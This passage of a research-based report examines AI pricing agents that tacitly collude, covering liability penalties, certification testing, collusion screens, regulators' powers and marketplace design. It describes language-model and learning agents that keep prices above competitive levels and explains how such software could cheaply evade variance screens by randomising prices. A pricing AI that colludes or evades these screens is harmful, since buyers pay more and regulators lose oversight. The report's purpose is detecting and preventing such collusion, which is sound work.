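If seller 1 alone makes its agent short-sighted, it loses 9 percent of its profit. If seller 2 then does the same, seller 1's profit falls to 32 percent below its starting level. A patient agent earns more than a short-sighted one whether the rival is patient (0.327 versus 0.298) or short-sighted (0.264 versus 0.223). A seller who knows this has no financial reason to be the first to make its agent short-sighted.

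Other limits can benefit the seller enough to cover their cost. Blocking messages and private data costs little and reduces legal risk. Requiring approval for prices above a certain level can keep the seller from losing profit because its software prices too high. For example, two patient GPT-5-mini agents charged 2.312, at which each seller would earn 0.239, well below the 0.327 that two patient DeepSeek agents would earn.

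For the limits that do reduce profit, someone else has to change the incentive. The mitigation study tried this by subtracting expected damages from the profit figures its agents saw:

$$\tilde\pi_t=\pi_t-\phi_t X_t,\qquad X_t=0.9\,X_{t-1}+0.15\,h_t$$

$h_t$ is the overcharge in period $t$, which is the price minus the competitive price, multiplied by sales. $X_t$ is the accumulated liability, and $\phi_t$ is the probability of detection, which rises when prices stay high. If two sellers hold the monopoly price, each has a liability of about 0.25, and the detection probability is 0.66. Their profit falls from 0.337 to about 0.17, less than they would earn by competing. Expected damages are close to zero at prices below about 1.56.

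With the first prompt, the average price fell from 1.730 to 1.508, although nobody had told the agents about the damages. A profit goal can therefore produce nearly competitive prices if high prices stop being profitable. But the regulator in this experiment knew the competitive price exactly, and the penalties were sized to suit the simulation. Real sellers also face no damages for tacit collusion, because it is legal.

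The study's most effective measure was adding a third seller that set random prices around 1.473. The two agents' average price fell to 1.325, below the competitive price of 1.389 for the three-seller market. But no seller would pay to add a competitor, and part of the drop would come from adding any competitor.

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* proposes compulsory testing before an agent can set prices. The tests would be secret, regularly updated, and based on the agent's prices and profits. Each agent would be tested against copies of itself and a range of other rivals, and would pass only if its pricing was sensible and near the competitive level. A certificate would cover one fixed prompt and lapse if anyone changed the prompt or the model's training. Small shops could then rely on a certified product, and a careful seller would no longer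 be at a disadvantage.

The paper supports this proposal by claiming that instructions can't reliably prevent collusion, but its GPT-5.4 result weakens that claim. There is still a good argument for testing, because the same sentence lowered one model's price and raised another's. The proposal is only an outline and doesn't specify how close to the competitive price an agent would have to stay. Until certification is compulsory, a vendor has little reason to submit an agent whose high prices please the sellers who use it.

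## Detecting collusion from market prices, and what marketplaces can change

Until certification becomes compulsory, a competition authority that suspects the two grinder sellers has to start with their public prices. The marketplace also knows their sales, the time of every price change and who held the Buy Box, but not the instructions or code behind the prices. Both the authority and the marketplace can run a screen, a statistical test on market data that flags patterns worth investigating. In *Cartel Screening and Machine Learning*, Harrington and Imhof look for patterns that fit collusion better than competition, and for abrupt changes that could mark the start or end of a cartel.

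### Prices that jump or stop moving

Screening for high prices is difficult because costs are hard to observe, which leaves the question "compared to what?", as Abrantes-Metz, Froeb and Taylor put it in *A Variance Screen for Collusion*. Comparing a market with its own past partly avoids this problem. The analyst picks a period that was probably competitive, estimates how prices depended on costs and demand during it, and uses that estimate to predict later prices. If actual prices rise above the prediction and stay there, the analyst looks for when the gap opened and what changed around then.

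A price break may have an innocent cause. If one of the two grinder sellers left the market, the other would raise its price from 1.473 to 1.80 without colluding. A supplier's price increase or a stock shortage that the analyst doesn't know about would also look like a break. The economics consultancy Oxera (2018) adds that testing for breaks assumes someone already suspects the industry and expects a break within a certain period. When pricing agents learn to collude, there is no meeting to indicate when the break occurred, and their prices may rise too gradually to show a jump.

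Another screen flags markets where prices vary unusually little, measured by the standard deviation of prices divided by their average. Abrantes-Metz, Froeb and colleagues studied a bid-rigging scheme that collapsed. After the collapse, the average price fell by 16 percent and the standard deviation rose by more than 200 percent, so the ratio rose to over 3.5 times its earlier level. They then searched petrol prices around Louisville from 1996 to 2002 for pockets of low variation and found none.

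Stable costs also produce stable prices, so two sellers who charge 1.473 every day look just as suspicious on this measure as two who charge 1.925. The screen would also miss many colluding agents, since about a third of sessions in Calvano and colleagues' main experiment ended in price cycles. Software could avoid the screen cheaply. If each grinder seller switched at random between 1.875 and 1.975 instead of holding 1.925, it would lose only about 0.5 percent of its profit. The screen therefore fails the standard set by Abrantes-Metz, Froeb and Taylor, who want a screen to be costly to avoid even when sellers know about it.

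### Reactions, resets and automation

To measure how sellers react to each other, an analyst lists every price change by seller 1 and records whether seller 2 changes its price soon afterwards, in which direction and by how much. The analyst then compares how often seller 2 follows with how often it changes its price when seller 1 hasn't. A repricer trying to win the Buy Box also matches price cuts quickly, so fast matching is more suspicious when margins are high. Two sellers with the same supplier may change their prices together without reacting to each other. Prices also have to be recorded more often than the sellers react, because hourly prices can't show who moved first if both repricers respond within five minutes.

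Detecting price cycles requires a different search, for a run of small price cuts followed by one large increase. The analyst then checks whether the increases come at regular times and whether rivals follow them. Averaging the price over the whole cycle avoids mistaking the undercutting phase for competition. Increases at night that rivals regularly follow resemble the strategy in Musolff's Amazon data. But a daily promotion that ends at midnight produces the same pattern, and so does a repricer that returns to its highest price after reaching its minimum.

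The study of German petrol stations suggests screening for collusion by looking for places where margins rise only once every local rival has adopted pricing software. The same pattern could appear without collusion if a chain changed its pricing at all its stations, or if a vendor sold most of its software in places where demand was already growing. Measuring margins also requires data on costs, which are easier to estimate for petrol than for coffee grinders.

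### Why most flags can be wrong

Nobody knows what share of product markets are collusive, but suppose 200 out of 10,000 are. A screen that catches 80 percent of the collusive markets and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others would flag 160 collusive markets and 490 others, so only about a quarter of its 650 flags would be right. If collusion were ten times rarer, only 16 of 515 flags would be right.

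Arve, Garcia Pires and colleagues (2023), in *The value of screening tools in cartel cases*, find that using several screens can reduce false alarms. An OECD column published by Competition Policy International (2023) also recommends using several, because no single screen detects every cartel. Reducing false alarms and detecting more cartels call for different rules for combining screens, as the table shows for two screens that are each as accurate as the one above.

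| Rule for flagging a market | Collusive markets flagged | Other markets flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One screen | 160 | 490 | 25% |
| Either of two screens, with unrelated errors | 192 | 956 | 17% |
| Both screens, with unrelated errors | 128 | 25 | 84% |
| Both screens, when half the false alarms recur | 128 | 245 | 34% |

Requiring both screens to flag a market helps most when their errors are unrelated. Screens for a break in the price level and a rise in margins are a poor combination, because an unseen shortage would trigger both.

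### From a flag to the software

Authorities mostly use screens to start investigations or decide which cases to examine first, according to *Data screening tools in competition investigations* (Pachnou and Westrik, 2022). Even a correct flag doesn't prove a violation, because screens can't tell explicit from tacit collusion. The OECD (2013) lists both this limit and the risk that firms will evade screens.

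Investigators should start with the checks that take the least work. They can look for sellers that left the market, products that ran out and supplier price increases, then ask the marketplace for the exact times of price changes. If the pattern remains unexplained, they can ask the sellers which software they use, with what settings, and whether they have discussed prices with anyone. Tests that need the algorithm or a seller's records take more work, so investigators should save them for the cases that are left.

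Regulators need legal powers to obtain those records, and most of these powers predate prompts and pricing agents. Under the UK's Competition Act 1998, the CMA can demand documents and information once it has reasonable grounds to suspect an infringement. Tacit collusion is not an infringement, so inquiries that don't require a suspected infringement may work better for investigating pricing agents. EU Regulation 1/2003 lets the European Commission investigate a whole sector and request information from its firms when, for example, rigid prices suggest that competition is restricted. In the US, Section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act lets the FTC order companies to answer written questions without first accusing them of anything.

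A stored prompt or log is information like any other, even though none of these provisions mentions prompts. The harder problem is that the information may not exist. A seller may have only a login to the vendor's website, while the vendor holds the code and another company runs the language model. If nobody kept the version of the agent that set the suspicious prices, an order can't recover it. An investigator therefore has good reason to contact vendors early and ask them to preserve records.

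The CMA says it is screening for algorithmic collusion and has built the expertise to examine algorithmic systems, including how users interact with them. It offers up to £250,000 for information about illegal cartels, and its leniency policy now covers the exchange of sensitive information through a shared algorithm. Rewards and leniency work only if somebody knows about the collusion, so they are nearly useless when agents learn to collude without anyone noticing.

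### Giving visibility to sellers who cut prices

A marketplace can change how it displays products without first proving that sellers are colluding. Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023), in *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*, studied rules that reward price cuts with more exposure to buyers. The simpler rule shows buyers only the cheapest sellers. If the two grinder sellers compete, they undercut each other for the one visible place until the price reaches cost. Buyers then pay less but can no longer choose between the products. The table gives the value buyers receive per 100 potential buyers, using the same welfare measure as before.

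| How the sellers behave | Both grinders visible | Only the cheaper one visible |
|---|---|---|
| They compete | 71.5, at a price of 1.473 | 100.5, at a price of 1.00 |
| They collude fully | 32.7, at a price of 1.925 | 29.1, at a price of 1.80 |

The rule therefore helps buyers when sellers already compete but harms them when sellers collude, because colluding sellers don't lower their prices enough to make up for the lost choice. Simulations with Q-learning agents in the working paper, Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2020), gave a similar result. Applying the rule to all buyers lowered prices by 7 percent but left buyers about 7 percent worse off. When the products were much closer substitutes, prices fell by 8 percent and buyers were 35 percent better off.

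A stronger rule also rewards past price cuts. The cheapest seller wins the visible place and keeps it as long as it doesn't raise its price and no rival undercuts it by more than a set cushion. Rivals then can't effectively punish a seller for cutting its price. Suppose the cushion is 0.30 and two colluding sellers charge 1.80, each getting the place half the time and earning 0.276 per period on average. Seller 1 cuts its price slightly, wins the place and earns about 0.55. In the next period it cuts to 1.30. To take the place back, seller 2 would now have to charge less than 1.00, the cost of a grinder. Seller 1 can therefore earn 0.283 in every later period, more than it earned by colluding, whatever seller 2 does. Seller 2 has the same incentive, so in theory the price falls to cost however patient the sellers are.

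In the simulations, the dynamic rule lowered prices by about 18 percent and made buyers 25 percent better off when 96 percent of them saw only one product. Buyers gained up to 50 percent when agents could also see who held the protected place. But when all buyers saw only one product, prices rose sharply again for agents without that information. An agent with no sales learns nothing from small price changes, and a large cushion causes a similar problem. When 70 percent of buyers saw only one product, the dynamic rule helped buyers in 68 percent of the 10,000 combinations of learning settings tested, compared with 13 percent for the simple rule.

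The dynamic rule also has drawbacks outside the simulation. It treats sellers unequally, and a new seller with slightly lower costs may be unable to undercut the protected seller by the margin the rule requires. A marketplace would also have to explain the rule to sellers so that their software could account for it.

### When the recommender rewards high prices

Most marketplaces already choose which products each buyer sees. Xu, Lee and Tan (2023), in *Algorithmic Collusion or Competition*, simulated three sellers with Q-learning agents and a recommender that usually showed each buyer two of their products. They based the buyers' behaviour on real data, which Foster School of Business' *When AI Algorithms Conspire* identifies as hotel bookings from Expedia. They averaged the results over 50 runs of three million periods each.

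| What the recommender maximises | Average price | Buyers' benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 2.38 | 0.375 |
| Nothing, random display | 1.66 | 0.477 |
| Buyers' benefit | 0.91 | 0.651 |

When the recommender's goal is revenue, a seller that raises its price loses some buyers but can gain exposure, because each sale brings in more revenue. Once all three sellers charge a high price, one that changes its price reduces revenue, so the recommender shows its product less often and its sales fall even if its rivals do nothing. Simpler agents that didn't plan ahead produced similar results, so sellers can reach these high prices without learning to retaliate.

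Serving buyers also roughly halved sellers' revenue compared with random display and made prices fluctuate more. Showing buyers more products didn't always help them. Their benefit rose from 0.552 to 0.651 when the recommender showed two products instead of one, but fell to 0.613 with three. With three, the average price rose to 1.31 because an expensive product that always appears will still attract buyers who prefer it. When products differed only in price, showing all three was best. A marketplace would therefore need to know how much its products differ to choose how many to show.

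### Blurring the data

A regulator could alter the data that pricing software receives instead of what buyers see. In *Too Noisy to Collude*, Zhang (2025) proposes adding small random errors to the market data that shared pricing software pools. In the model, the software gives each firm an estimate of its rival's demand. Colluding firms move step by step towards a common price, and the firm that wants the higher price pulls the other's price up. The errors slow this process, but large ones also lead honest firms to set bad prices.

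Zhang's pricing formula allows a rough estimate of the profit lost to noise in the market from Hansen and colleagues' study, where the competitive price is 0.40. If seller 1 overestimates seller 2's basic demand by 25 percent, it charges 0.425 and loses 0.4 percent of its profit. If its estimate is double the true demand, it charges 0.50 and loses about 6 percent. In an article for the website ProMarket, Zhang suggests that regulators first decide how far honest sellers' profits and buyers' welfare may vary, then add the most noise that keeps both within those limits.

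The proposal comes from a preliminary draft, and its model assumes that firms reach a shared price by averaging, whereas Calvano and colleagues' agents learned to punish price cuts. Software could also reduce the noise by taking repeated readings. If each reading has an independent error, averaging 100 readings of an unchanged figure cuts the typical error to a tenth. The grinder agents don't need pooled data anyway, since they can read each other's prices on the product page, where buyers need to see the true price.

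A marketplace might still be able to limit how precisely software can track a rival's prices. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) found that simulated agents colluded more when they updated their prices at the same time. Collusion was much more fragile when each agent saw only its rival's average price since the agent's own last update. The paper therefore suggests that platforms disclose averages over time instead of current prices. This would work only if sellers couldn't collect current prices from the website. Agents might also misjudge demand, as they might if rivals' prices were hidden altogether.

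### What the marketplace earns

A marketplace may not want to lower prices even if it can. The table shows how many grinders the two sellers would together sell per 100 potential buyers if both charged the same price, ignoring the effect of the marketplace's fee on their costs.

| Price | Units sold | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 1.473, the competitive price | 94.3 | 138.9 |
| 1.682, the Q-learning average in the working paper | 87.7 | 147.5 |
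| 1.729, the price with the highest revenue | 85.5 | 147.9 |
| 1.925, the monopoly price | 73.0 | 140.5 |

A marketplace that takes a percentage of revenue would earn 6 percent more at the Q-learning price than at the competitive price, while one that charges a fixed fee per unit would earn 7 percent less. A percentage commission therefore gives a marketplace a reason to leave moderately collusive agents alone, though not a reason to want full monopoly prices.

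Johnson and colleagues' supplement (2023) shows that the conflict depends on the market. If costs are high enough, collusive prices exceed the level that maximises revenue, so the dynamic rule can raise commission revenue by lowering prices. Lower prices could also attract more shoppers. The working paper's simulations imply that, in the grinder market, the dynamic rule would reduce commission revenue unless the number of shoppers grew by at least 2 percent for every 1 percent improvement in buyers' welfare. With closer substitutes, growth of 0.3 percent would be enough.

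The same conflict can affect the price suggestions that marketplaces send to sellers. *Algorithm Design Meets Information Design* (Hickok, 2024) proves in a theoretical model that the suggestions that are best for the platform reveal all it knows about demand and are the worst possible for buyers. This holds whether sellers compete or collude.

The Foster School's article suggests that regulators could require platforms to disclose whether their recommenders aim for revenue, customer satisfaction or something else. A useful disclosure would also have to include the weight on each goal, because many recommenders combine several goals, and in simulations by Xu and colleagues, prices rose steadily as the weight on revenue increased.
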